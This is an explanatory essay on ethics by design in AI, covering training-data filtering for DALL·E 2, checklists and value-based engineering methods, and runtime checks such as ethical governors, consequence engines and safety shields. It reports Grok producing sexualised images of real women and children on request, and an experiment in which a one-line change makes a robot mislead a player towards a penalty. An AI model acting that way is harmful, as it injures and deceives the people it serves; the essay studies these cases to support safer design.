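# Preventive ethics by design in AI engineering, and whether ethical constraints are compatible with full functionality

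## What does it mean to build ethics into an AI system?

Ethics by design is an approach to engineering in which developers build ethical requirements into a system as they develop it, alongside its technical requirements. It could apply to any technology, but its advocates have mostly written about artificial intelligence (AI). They claim that preventing harm is better than remedying it, and that a well-designed system can meet its ethical requirements and still serve all its other legitimate purposes.

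OpenAI's DALL·E 2, a program released in 2022 that draws pictures from written descriptions, shows how engineers can try to design a harm out instead of repairing it after release. Such programs learn from hundreds of millions of captioned images, and if some are pornographic or gory, they learn to draw those too. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how engineers removed violent and sexual images before training. They built classifiers (programs that sort images into categories) from a few hundred examples of each kind, improved them with more human labelling, and ran them on the whole collection. The engineers set the classifiers to err on the side of removal, so about 5% of the images were discarded, most of them harmless. To test the filtering, they trained one version of a related model, GLIDE, on the full collection and another on the filtered one. The second generally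 produced less explicit or graphic content when asked for it. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that the company extended this filtering for the successor model.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, dealt with a similar harm much later, after the images had been published. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok's account to alter photographs of real women and children, taking off their clothes or putting them in sexual poses. Grok made and publicly posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), which drew on separate estimates by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate. After an international backlash, X announced restrictions on 14 January 2026 (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation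 in Grok*). These could stop further images but could not undo the ones already in circulation. The timing clearly differs from that of OpenAI's filter, but the comparison is otherwise loose, since Grok worked from photographs that users supplied, while the filter governed what a model learned to draw.

European law now requires the earlier kind of action for this harm. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has banned "nudification" apps since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Providers may not place an AI system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against producing such material, for example safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

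### Codes, rules of use and compensation

Definitions of ethics by design differ slightly in which stages of a system's life they cover. AI4People's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024) includes monitoring as well as design and development. *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021), guidance written at the European Commission's request, focuses more on development and provides separate guidelines for deployment and use. It aims to prevent ethical problems by addressing them during development "rather than trying to fix them later in the process". The narrower definition is more useful here because it leaves open how much has to be done after release.

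An ethics code sets out principles for people and companies to follow, but it may not affect how a given program works. In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, the philosopher Emanuele Ratti (2025) distinguishes "ethics and AI" from "ethics in AI". In the first, people judge a system's outputs or goal against principles that exist independently of it, such as human rights, and they hardly need to look inside the system. In the second, they change the system's own structure, which includes the data it learns from, the learning procedure and the resulting model. For example, objecting that a mortgage program rejects applicants on unlawful grounds is the first kind of work, while changing the data or the measure of success to stop this is the second. The second kind is what distinguishes ethics by design, but engineers also need the first to supply the principles they build in.

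Rules of use apply to the people who operate a system. A company can forbid its customers to upload a stranger's photograph, but some will do it anyway. If the system cannot generate a nude image of the stranger, whether customers obey the rule matters much less. Compensation comes after somebody has been hurt, when a court or an insurer decides who pays. The prospect of paying may well make a company more careful, but the payment itself repairs harm rather than preventing it.

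### From privacy to ethics

The model for ethics by design came from data protection. Ann Cavoukian, as Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, Canada, wrote seven principles for building privacy into information systems and business practices. In *Privacy by Design*, she connects them to the older Fair Information Practices, which are rules on matters such as consent and limits on data collection, and intends her principles to go further. She wanted organisations to commit to standards generally higher than the law required.

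The wider phrase "ethics by design" came into use in European research in the mid-to-late 2010s, and politicians soon took it up. On 12 February 2019, the European Parliament adopted a resolution, *Comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics*, by 572 votes to 54, with 45 abstentions. The resolution states that any AI model deployed "should have ethics by design". Parliament also called for a charter of best practice for companies, measures to ensure consent to the use of personal data, and clear liability rules, so it apparently did not expect ethical design to replace these measures. By then, researchers had proposed criteria for ethical design but no complete method for carrying it out.

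A year later, Esteban García-Cuesta, a data scientist at the Universidad Europea de Madrid, tried to explain the phrase in engineering terms. *Artificial Intelligent Ethics in the Digital Era* (García-Cuesta, 2020) states six principles and credits the privacy approach for them. The influence is easiest to see when the two approaches are compared side by side.

| Cavoukian's seven privacy principles | What the developer has to do | García-Cuesta's six principles for AI |
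|---|---|---|
| 1. Proactive not reactive; preventative not remedial | Anticipate invasions of privacy and stop them before they happen | 1. Preventive not remedial |
| 2. Privacy as the default | Protect personal data even if the individual does nothing | No counterpart |
| 3. Privacy embedded into design | Make privacy part of the core system, with no bolting on afterwards | 2. Ethics embedded into design |
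| 4. Full functionality: positive-sum, not zero-sum | Satisfy every legitimate objective along with privacy | 3. Full functionality |
| 5. End-to-end security | Secure the data from collection to destruction | 4. Internal and external security |
| 6. Visibility and transparency | Let outsiders verify that the system works as promised | 5. Transparency |
| 7. Respect for user privacy | Put the individual's interests first | 6. Respect for human rights |

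Some of the adaptations change little more than a noun, while others extend the original principle. Cavoukian's security principle protects data, whereas García-Cuesta's protects the system throughout its life, including its ethical rules, which an intruder might otherwise rewrite. Transparency becomes the assurance that a system follows its stated ethical rules and that users and providers can see that it does. García-Cuesta's principle of respect for human rights includes practical measures such as remote control by humans and the reporting of malfunctions.

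The omitted principle is privacy as the default. Cavoukian tells designers to choose the most protective setting when the need for personal information is unclear. Perhaps the principle was left out because privacy has an obvious safe setting, which is to collect nothing, while it is hard to say what the safe setting would be for fairness or a chatbot's honesty. Still, the omission leaves developers without a rule for cases nobody has thought about.

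Most of what the approach promises depends on two of its six principles. One of them, "preventive not remedial", means that protections are in place before any harm occurs. García-Cuesta takes the wording almost exactly from Cavoukian, who says that Privacy by Design offers no remedies for infractions once they have occurred. Yet elsewhere in the same document, she requires organisations to set up complaint and redress mechanisms. So even in the original, prevention comes first but is not an organisation's only obligation to people.

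"Full functionality" is the bolder claim. García-Cuesta holds that ethics should be "complementary" to an AI system's other functions, and rejects a choice between an ethical system and a functional one. In Cavoukian's terms, the relation is positive-sum, meaning that both sides can gain. In a zero-sum relation, one side gains only what the other loses. Her example of a false zero-sum choice is privacy versus security.

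Cavoukian wants designers to accommodate all *legitimate* interests and objectives, whereas García-Cuesta wants them to accommodate all *possible* objectives that the system can perform. Read literally, García-Cuesta's version would include undressing strangers in photographs, which he is very unlikely to have meant. Dainow and Brey say that a project should not go ahead if the system's aim is fundamentally incompatible with ethical values. The defensible claim is therefore Cavoukian's, that a system can meet its ethical requirements without losing any of its other legitimate functions. She also qualifies it, saying only that trade-offs are "often" unnecessary and that designers should optimise all requirements to the greatest extent possible.

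García-Cuesta offers the principles as an untested first attempt. The 2020 paper contains a sketch of software that would check a system's possible actions against ethical rules before carrying one out, but it has no working system or measurements, so other evidence is needed to show whether full functionality is attainable.

### Why design matters, and how far

Building ethics into an AI system presupposes that design choices are not morally neutral. For example, an app that automatically collects its users' personal information and passes it on without their informed consent violates their privacy almost regardless of how or when they use it, so the wrong lies in the design. The familiar opposing view, that a tool is only as good or bad as the person using it, is right, or partly right, about many consequences.

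A technical choice can have social effects that its designers did not intend. When OpenAI's engineers filtered sexual and violent images out of a model's training data, the model drew fewer women. Given the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on unfiltered images already produced more men than women, and the one trained on filtered images produced men almost exclusively. The filter had probably removed more pictures of women, either because the original collection showed women in sexualised contexts more often or because the classifiers were themselves biased. In the remaining captions, the word "woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" only 6%. The engineers corrected this by giving extra weight in training to the kinds of image that the filter had reduced most. In OpenAI's simplified example, a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs from an evenly split collection,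 and counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. After the correction, both words were within about 1% of their original frequency, which suggests that it largely removed the effect, although counting words is a rather crude measure.

Building ethics into a system does not allow a designer to promise an ethical outcome. Design can make a system more likely to realise a value, but the circumstances in which people deploy and use it can override the designer's efforts. A medical chatbot that gives sound general information can still do harm in a clinic that treats it as a doctor. Dainow and Brey speak of minimising the chance that ethical concerns will arise. García-Cuesta uses the word "guarantee", but makes it depend on outside authorities overseeing the system from its inception until its retirement.

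### The engineering terms

A requirement is a condition that a system has to meet, and engineers normally write requirements down before they build. Dainow and Brey define ethical requirements as the conditions under which a system achieves its goals ethically, and they want developers to treat them like any other requirement. Some ethical requirements add a feature, such as a spoken emergency stop for a machine that obeys spoken commands and could injure someone. Others apply to how a team works, such as a duty to record how it checked its data for bias.

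A constraint is a condition that a design or an action must satisfy, whatever else it achieves. García-Cuesta uses this idea to extend the textbook definition of an AI system, which is a system that perceives its environment and takes the actions that maximise its chance of achieving its goals. An ethical AI system, in his definition, does the same "under some restrictions". For example, a delivery robot with the goal of arriving quickly would look for the fastest route that does not endanger pedestrians, rather than the fastest route overall.

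OpenAI's filter involved a trade-off, because a setting strict enough to catch nearly all the violent and sexual images also removed a great many innocent ones. Some apparent trade-offs turn out not to be real. OpenAI also found that its earlier models sometimes reproduced training images exactly, which raised copyright and privacy questions. A test with 50,000 prompts produced a few hundred true copies, mostly of simple graphics that had many near-duplicates in the training data. Removing near-duplicates cut the data by almost a quarter, and the engineers feared that the pictures would get worse. But human judges slightly preferred the pictures from the model trained on the smaller collection, and the engineers found no copies when they repeated the test.

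Developers shape a modern AI model in two main stages, pretraining and fine-tuning. In pretraining, the first and more general stage, a language model learns from a very large body of text and an image model from a very large collection of pictures. Fine-tuning is later training that adjusts the model's behaviour. OpenAI's engineers used it to test their correction for bias. They trained the filtered model further with the new weights until its pictures came much closer to those of the unfiltered one. They had filtered so strictly before pretraining because a developer can always teach a model something new later, but in OpenAI's experience it is much harder to make it forget what it has learned.

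## How is a moral value turned into engineering requirements?

OpenAI's engineers could filter out explicit images because people could label examples of what they wanted removed. A value such as fairness or dignity is much less specific, and two teams may understand it differently, so developers have to decide what it means for their particular system before they can build or test anything. Many apparently never do. *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 159 studies and concluded that in practice developers either leave out ethical requirements or mostly state them as high-level aims.

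Dainow and Brey try to fill this gap with a fixed list of values and a set of tasks that follow from them. Developers who use the IEEE 7000 standard instead begin by asking the people a system will affect which values are at stake, then work from their answers.

### From six values to 63 tasks

Dainow and Brey wrote their guidance for researchers applying to Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. It grew out of two EU-funded projects, SHERPA and SIENNA. It is not official EU guidance, and applicants can choose another approach.

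The six values are respect for human agency, privacy, fairness, well-being, transparency and accountability. Human agency covers people's freedom, dignity and ability to make their own decisions, and well-being extends to society and the environment. A development team gets from these values to a finished system in five steps.

The first of five steps is assessment, in which the team compares the system's purpose with the six values and rethinks the purpose if it violates any of them. In the second step, instantiation, the team turns each value into ethical requirements for this particular system. In the third, mapping, it finds specific features or procedures for each requirement. Fairness, for example, might lead to a formal check for bias before anyone uses a dataset. In the fourth, application, the team decides where each measure belongs in its usual workflow. The last step, implementation,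 is the development work itself and takes most of the time.

Lu and colleagues treat privacy, safety and fairness as qualities of the whole system, like reliability, and engineers already have ways of designing for such qualities. In their account, transparency, human control and accountability usually need functions of their own, such as a way for users to challenge a decision.

Because teams organise their work differently, Dainow and Brey divide development into six general phases and attach tasks to each.

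| Phase | Number of tasks | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Specification of objectives | 2 | Ask outside stakeholders which ethical issues they see |
| 2. Specification of requirements | 5 | Assess the ethical risks of the complete design plan |
| 3. High-level design | 21 | Plan how the system will record its own decisions |
| 4. Data collection and preparation | 6 | Check that the data represents the relevant groups of people |
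| 5. Detailed design and development | 21 | Check the algorithm for bias |
| 6. Testing and evaluation | 8 | Find out whether users understand the system's limits |

Two thirds of the tasks fall in the two design phases, probably because some features are very hard to add later. For people to review a system's decisions, for instance, many of its parts have to keep readable records from the start.

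The tasks vary widely in how specific they are. One includes a warning that error logs may expose personal data, while another is to consider "all possible negative impacts on relevant groups". The vagueness is partly deliberate, since nobody can foresee every use of AI. A team can skip tasks that do not apply and may need to add others.

### Following one requirement through

Suppose a city wants a chatbot to answer questions about parking permits. Dainow and Brey require developers, as a matter of transparency, to make it clear to users that they are dealing with an AI system. When the team specifies its requirements, it checks the planned design against this rule and adds two requirements of its own. The chatbot must have a way to tell users that it is an AI system, and its interface and answers should, as far as possible, avoid giving the impression that it is human.

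During high-level design, the team checks whether any planned feature could mislead people. It would probably have to remove a human name and a photograph of a smiling clerk. The team also plans a notice, or perhaps a form that users accept before they start. Dainow and Brey warn that a label may not be enough, because some people do not know what "chatbot" means. The programmers then build the notice during detailed design and development.

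During testing, the team checks whether the notice appears and whether users understand they are talking to a machine. If users do not, the team has to take the failure as seriously as a bug and keep working until the system meets the requirement.

The requirement began as something developers had to disclose, which they could have done in small print, and became stricter when it required users to understand what was disclosed. Dainow and Brey do not specify how many users must understand it. The team still has to decide whether nine in ten is enough, and whether it matters which users do not understand.

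### Asking the people affected

In 2016, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that publishes technical standards, began work on a standard process for dealing with ethical concerns during system design. The resulting standard, IEEE 7000, is now also an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) describes the method that informed it. Spiekermann was the main author of the standard's first drafts, but the article gives the two researchers' own views, so it is a better guide to the standard's approach than to its exact wording.

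They tried the method on a telemedicine start-up, which they call TM. Its patients would speak to a general practitioner by video, get a first diagnosis and, if necessary, a referral to a specialist whom other doctors had rated highly.

Value-based engineering starts with a list of everyone whom the system could affect, including people who will never use it. For TM, the list had 20 entries. Among them were students who might want a sick note on the day of an exam, elderly people without internet access, and young doctors who had not yet earned a reputation. Representatives of such groups then answer three questions, each based on an ethical theory:

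- What good and bad consequences could the system have? (Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their results.)
- How could widespread use damage people's character? (Virtue ethics, which is about being a good person.)
- Which of these values matter so much that everyone should have to protect them? (Duty ethics.)

All three theories belong to the Western canon, so Spiekermann and Winkler also require a question from the ethical tradition of the region where the system will operate. They did not use one for TM.

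TM's business plan mentioned 12 values, such as efficiency and convenience. The three questions produced 467 possible effects, 253 good and 214 bad. Some would not usually appear in a business plan. Doctors who rated one another might become competitive and dishonest, and patients might find it easier to lie to a doctor on a screen, but shy patients could get advice on embarrassing problems without visiting a surgery.

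A "value expert", who knows both ethics and technology, groups this material. At TM, remarks about anonymity, data security and control over health records all came under privacy. The sorting took several days and left 14 core values. The researchers mainly looked for the values people mentioned most often, but they warn that a rarely mentioned value may be more important. The expert should therefore use judgment and check the result with the stakeholders.

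The company's leaders then rank the core values, and the ranking can change the whole product. Spiekermann and Winkler advised TM to put knowledge first and become a platform where doctors help one another with difficult cases. The platform would have stored and shared a lot of patient data, which would have required strong security. TM's chief executive put equality first and wanted a simple help desk that would refer any patient to a good specialist, whatever their income or insurance. A help desk needs to store very little data, so protecting privacy would cost less.

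Finally, the team divides each core value into more specific qualities and writes requirements for each quality. For example, informed consent is a quality of privacy, and it leads to requirements such as an easy way to refuse. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend setting a minimum level for each requirement, which Dainow and Brey's rule about chatbots lacks. An "Ethical Value Register" uses numbered entries to link requirements to the values behind them, and records who approved the priorities. An auditor can therefore trace a feature back to the value it serves.

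Requirements that protect life, health or important legal rights go through a formal risk analysis. The team asks what would happen if the system failed to meet the requirement, lists the realistic threats and chooses a safeguard against each. Less critical requirements go into ordinary development, with a lighter version of the same analysis.

Some requirements are not implemented in software. To prevent bias against uninsured patients, TM's engineers could leave insurance status off the doctor's screen. But the five requirements that Spiekermann and Winkler give as examples for equality are all organisational. Software could not supply what TM needed most, which was specialists willing to treat poor patients at a price those patients could afford.

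### When values conflict

TM's ratings would make referrals efficient, but they could damage doctors' respect for one another. Spiekermann and Winkler would settle such a conflict by ranking the values, following the philosopher Max Scheler, who held that values have a natural order. A higher value lasts longer, satisfies people more deeply and depends less on other things for its worth. Respect ranks above efficiency because it makes sense to ask what efficiency is good for, but hardly anyone would ask that about respect. In their view, leaders should choose the higher value within the limits of the law and human rights, and should sometimes give up a product altogether.

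This ranking is only as convincing as Scheler's theory. It is also less helpful when both values seem to rank high, as patients' privacy and doctors' knowledge do in the platform the researchers recommended.

A year into the project, TM's chief executive was warned that the ratings could cause distrust, but did not want to hear it. The company spent another year negotiating with doctors' associations, which in the end refused to cooperate, and the chief executive then abandoned the ratings. Stakeholders had said that TM would depend on the support of the medical profession, so the analysis seems to have found a real risk. But this is one case, reported by the method's own designers, and the company did not act on the warning when doing so would have saved the most time.

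Dainow and Brey do not rank their six values. They settle some conflicts in advance. For example, they do not accept trade secrets as an excuse for secrecy, since a company can show the details in confidence to a trusted third party. In other cases they want both values and leave the team to decide how to achieve them. For instance, developers should collect as little personal data as possible, but they should also check that the data reflects differences in race, health and religion, which is difficult without recording those details. When a requirement is technically impossible to meet, its importance depends on the system. A program that approves loans must be able to explain each decision, while one that manages appointments can explain less.

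*A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems* (Muhlenbach, 2020) describes a search for designs that sacrifice none of the values, using an "ethical matrix", a table with a row for each group of stakeholders and a column for each value. In a music streaming service for independent artists, listeners wanted recommendations that suited their taste, and artists wanted to reach new listeners. Muhlenbach and colleagues measured how much pieces of music differ and had the service recommend music moderately different from what a listener already liked. A fan of trip hop would get dub or acid house, but not classical music. Muhlenbach presents this as respecting all the values but also calls it a compromise between diversity and usefulness. A listener who only wants more trip hop gets a slightly worse service, at least until the system adapts to the complaints.

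### Objections to a ready-made method

Critics object that Dainow and Brey choose the values in advance. Dainow and Brey reply that the six values have wide international support and that many correspond to human rights. A team may add or remove values, although it would have to work out the tasks for any new value itself. This is a reasonable defence of the list, but it does not show that the list is complete for a given product. The list contains nothing as specific as rivalry between doctors, which TM's stakeholders noticed when asked an open question.

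Another complaint is that developers who work through tasks have little room to reflect. Dainow and Brey respond by distinguishing routine issues from special ones. Routine issues, such as the handling of personal data, come up in almost every project and need little fresh thought. For special issues, they want an ethical assessment early in the project, preferably by an ethicist working with the developers. Engineers generally have no training in ethical analysis, so it makes sense to spare them that work where possible. But somebody still has to recognize special issues, and the guidance recommends an ethicist only if one is available. A small company without one could easily treat an unusual problem as routine.

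The method may also be too cumbersome, with about 30 pages to read and dozens of tasks to fit into a team's normal work. Dainow and Brey reply that nobody can deal with ethics seriously in a few hours and that developers have to learn the method only once. They add that even half a percent of a project lasting several person-years could amount to weeks or months. This seems too optimistic, because half a percent of five person-years is about six working days, or about 45 minutes for each of the 63 tasks. Some tasks will not apply, and others overlap with work a careful team does anyway, but a team that takes the method seriously will probably need much more than half a percent of the project's time.

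Spiekermann and Winkler expect development costs to rise because companies will need value experts, stakeholder representatives and more documentation. They also think the method suits companies that are still forming their plans, or are in enough ethical trouble to change them. Small firms have a further problem because they build much of their software from other companies' components. TM could pay only five people and had to use an outside video service, and it might not have been able to control how that service handled patient data.

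### Do codes and methods change engineers' decisions?

The simplest way to influence engineers is to give them a code of ethics, but the best-known test of this found no effect. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories about ethical decisions at work and asked how they would respond. The researchers told some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body. According to NC State (2018), the researchers' university, these participants' answers did not differ significantly from the others'.

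A study of this size could miss a small effect, and it recorded what people said they would do rather than what they did. It also tested a document that people read, not tasks built into their work. If anything, the result supports Dainow and Brey's decision to give engineers tasks instead of principles. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a website about software engineering research, highlights that in the same data, participants who knew a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in it. People may therefore learn more from real cases than from rules, but the sample for this comparison was very small.

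Ethical methods did better in a test of product planning. In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) asked 71 master's students in Vienna to plan one of three products: an app for bicycle couriers, a smart teddy bear or a telemedicine system. The students first made a product roadmap, an ordinary business plan that sets out a product's future features. Several weeks later, after six hours of teaching on ethical theories, they planned the same product again using the three questions from value-based engineering. Most students planning the first two products worked alone, while those planning the telemedicine system worked in teams.

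The roadmaps mentioned no harmful effects, whereas students named an average of ten when they used the ethical questions. They also came up with an average of 17.8 new ideas that involved a value, compared with 5.4 in the roadmaps. Most of the values in the roadmaps were technical, such as security and ease of use. The ethical questions led students to think more about individuals and relationships, for example whether a child who always had a digital companion would be less brave without it.

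The difference is large, but the design of the study exaggerates what ethical theory contributed. The utilitarian question asked for harms, whereas the roadmap exercise was about technology, competitors and customers. A plain request to list ten things that could go wrong might have done nearly as well. All the students made the roadmap first, so they knew the product better when they reached the ethical questions. Bednar and Spiekermann partly corrected for the order by counting repeated ideas only once and crediting them to the roadmap. They acknowledge that a student sample is a weakness, since experienced managers might plan differently.

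In the same study, only about 1% of the value ideas from the ethical exercise concerned the environment, although the students were planning electronic toys and online services that use energy and create waste. Dainow and Brey's fixed list of values would have reminded them to consider it. Combining the list with open questions to stakeholders might catch more than either would alone.

All this evidence is about the ideas planners come up with. Planners are more likely to prevent harms they have thought of, but the company may ignore their list, as TM's chief executive did at first, or choose safeguards that do not work. In *Ethics as a service*, Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021) found little evidence that tools for putting AI principles into practice affect how well people can govern the resulting systems. They consider almost all such tools either too flexible, so that a company can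 pick whichever meaning of fairness suits it, or too strict to fit different circumstances. Developers may also treat a tool as a test to pass once, and drop the ethical features before release. Morley and colleagues still think the effort is worthwhile, partly because medicine has turned abstract principles into working rules.

To find out whether a method prevents harm, researchers would need to compare released products built with and without it, and count the errors, complaints or injuries. Spiekermann and Winkler doubt that anyone can fully measure whether a product has achieved its values. They suggest measuring "ethical maturity" by how many core values the design addresses. This would show how careful the engineers were, but a carefully documented product can still hurt people.

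More recent work makes such a test easier to set up. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) argues that the IEEE 7000 series often lacks enforceable controls, and proposes checkpoints at every stage from data collection to monitoring after release. A system that misses a threshold for performance and safety, legal compliance or environmental impact cannot move on to the next stage. Because the thresholds are explicit, an outsider can see whether a team met them. Catapang also set the criteria for success before any trial, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards to make the checkpoints look effective. The paper describes how to run the trial but does not report one.

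## Can a system check its own actions before it takes them?

Catapang's checkpoints hold a system back until it meets a threshold. Engineers can also put a checkpoint inside the running system, where a separate component tests each action before the system carries it out. The check comes before any harm and leaves the rest of the system largely unchanged, so in principle the system loses only the actions that break a rule.

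García-Cuesta proposes a system with three parts. The controller interacts with the outside world and works out which actions are possible. The simulation module contains a copy of the controller, a model of the surroundings, a model of the person or machine the system is dealing with, and the ethical rules that apply. These include general rules and rules for particular fields, such as driving. The ethical evaluation module checks the options against the rules and sends the results to the controller, which then acts.

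Suppose a driverless car comes up behind a parked lorry. Its controller lists three options: pass on the left, pass on the right or stop. The simulation module predicts that passing on the left would put the car in the path of a cyclist, passing on the right would take it onto a crowded pavement, and stopping would delay it by a minute. The evaluation module rejects the two options that endanger people, and the controller stops the car. A log records the decision so that an outside authority can inspect it later. García-Cuesta does not explain what the car should do if every option breaks a rule, or how accurate the predictions have to be. Researchers had already run into both problems when building such systems.

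### The ethical governor and the consequence engine

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, placed a checking component, the governor, between an armed drone's controller and the parts that carry out its commands. They wrote the laws of war and a mission's rules as logical statements. The governor turns sensor data into statements of the same kind, for example that a target is near a cultural landmark. It permits a lethal action only if the action breaks no prohibition and a mission rule requires it. It then looks for the weapon and release point that would harm the fewest bystanders, and blocks the action if the expected harm is still too great for the importance of the target.

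In one simulated test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. An attack there would have broken the rule protecting cultural property, so the governor blocked it and the drone continued its mission. The test used hypothetical weapon data, and the design assumes that a drone can accurately tell soldiers from civilians, which is perhaps the hardest part of the problem.

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) took a different approach, which they call a consequence engine. It simulates the robot and its surroundings to predict how each possible action would affect the robot and anyone nearby, and gives each outcome a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). In their example, a person is walking towards a hole in the ground and the robot has four possible actions.

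| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it would move ahead and to the right, even though two other actions would leave the robot unharmed, because a minor collision is less dangerous for the person than a fall.

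The governor deals only with lethal actions, and it can only change or block them. The consequence engine compares everything the robot could do, including doing nothing, so it can make a robot step in to help. Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* describes the engine as a governor too, running alongside the normal controller and only inhibiting bad actions. In practice, this differs little from choosing an action, since inhibiting all the others has the same effect.

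The two designs also reflect different ethical theories. The engine evaluates actions by their results. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* explains that this is practical because a simulation can estimate results, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties. But Arkin's prohibitions are fairly close to duties, so engineers can apparently program at least a short list of duties for a narrow purpose.

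### One rescue and two

Winfield and colleagues tested their engine with small wheeled robots called e-pucks in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The hole was a virtual 60-centimetre square that only the ethical robot could detect. A second robot, with a simple controller and no consequence engine, stood in for the person. Every half second, a laptop simulated about 30 possible actions for the ethical robot, each ten seconds ahead.

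On its own, the ethical robot always got round the hole and reached its goal. When the stand-in headed for the hole, the ethical robot left its route and moved close enough to set off the stand-in's collision avoidance, which turned the stand-in away from the hole. This worked in every run. The ethical robot still reached its goal after the detour, which is roughly what full functionality means.

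The results were much worse with two stand-ins, both heading for the hole from the same distance. In 33 runs, the ethical robot saved at least one of them about 58% of the time and both only 9% of the time. It saved neither in the other 14 or so runs. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models, part 2*, describes the robot as "dithering" in one such run, since the engine gave neither stand-in priority and the robot ran out of time. Even the successes depended a lot on chance, because the robots never started at exactly the same place or moment, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one stand-in first.

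Even a crude rule like "save the one on the left" would probably have prevented most of the dithering. The researchers deliberately left such a rule out because they thought it should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. They are right that the question is ethical, but leaving it open was also a choice, and it led to the worst possible result in about four runs out of ten.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) gives more assurance that an engine does what its designers intended. It uses model checking, which examines every state a program can reach, to confirm that a model of the consequence engine protects people from harm when it can. But people still have to set the ethical priorities beforehand, and the system can only rank individuals and then outcomes. This ranking is too simple for a home robot that has to weigh its owner's privacy against a duty to report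 an accident.

Evidence from real machines is also scarce. Apart from their own group's work, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one project that had given robots even limited moral principles.

### A one-line change

Such a component can serve a harmful purpose as easily as a good one. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, made a humanoid robot the assistant in a simple game. The player, again a robot, had to walk to one of two buttons, one earning a reward and the other a penalty. Only the assistant had information about which was which. It predicted where the player was heading and simulated five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either button. For each predicted outcome, it calculated one score for the player (*q*ₚ) and one for itself (*q*ᵣ). The further each ended up from the wrong button, the higher its score.

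A single line of code set the total score, *q*, that the assistant tried to maximise:

- **Ethical, *q* = *q*ₚ.** The assistant pointed to the right button whenever the player headed for the wrong one.
- **Competitive, *q* = *q*ᵣ.** It went to the right button itself, whatever the player did.
- **Aggressive, *q* = −*q*ₚ.** It pointed to the wrong button whenever the player headed for the right one.

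Better predictions of human behaviour would make all three versions more effective. García-Cuesta addresses part of this danger by requiring robustness, meaning that nothing should be able to alter a system's ethical rules. In his example, somebody deletes "don't" from a rule against age discrimination, a change as small as the one in the experiment. Arkin and colleagues' design similarly prevents anyone from changing the stored laws of war without a special two-key permission.

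Locks of this kind do not stop a manufacturer, who holds the keys. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making each robot confirm its rules with a secure server, but doubted that this would deter a determined designer. They concluded that engineering cannot prevent misuse, and that preventing it requires regulation backed by law. The outside authorities in García-Cuesta's design could at least test such a robot without notice.

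### Shielding

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its errors can be dangerous if it is driving a real car. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed adding a "shield", a component that works out the safe actions in advance and either gives the program a list of them or replaces any unsafe action the program chooses.

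Engineers supply a safety rule in formal logic, such as "the tank must never overflow", and a rough model of what the environment can do. A program then treats the problem as a game against the environment. It removes every state that breaks the rule, then every state from which the environment could force the system into a removed state, and repeats the second step until it finds no more states to remove. The shield permits every action that is certain to lead to one of the remaining states and blocks the rest.

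For example, a robot on a grid of nine squares can move one square up, down, left or right. It must never fall into the stairwell. A conveyor belt in the centre square carries anything on it into the stairwell at the next step, whatever the robot does.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | Floor | Floor | Charger |
| **Middle** | Robot | Belt | Stairwell |
| **Bottom** | Floor | Floor | Floor |

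The program removes the stairwell and then the belt, because the robot can't escape from the belt. It then stops, because each of the other seven squares has at least one safe move. The shield blocks five of the 17 moves from those squares, three onto the belt and two directly into the stairwell. The robot can still reach the charger in three moves, up once and right twice, and no route is shorter.

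The shield forbids an action only if it could lead to a violation, which Alshiekh and colleagues call "minimum interference". A cruder rule, such as "stay at least one square away from the stairwell", would have blocked access to the charger.

How much a shield interferes also depends on the model. In one of the researchers' examples, a 100-litre water tank has a valve that lets in up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The shield keeps the valve shut above 93 litres, because another 6 litres could fill the tank. If engineers could show that the inflow never exceeded 1 litre a second, the same rule would let the valve open at up to 96 litres.

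The researchers tried shields on grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and *Seaquest*, a submarine video game. The shielded learners did at least as well as the unshielded ones in every case, and in most cases they learned faster. One reason is that a learner can update its estimates for several actions after a single step. It may submit its three top-ranked actions in order, and if all three are unsafe, the shield substitutes a fourth and the learner can update its estimates for all four. The shielded car also never crashed, so it never had to start again.

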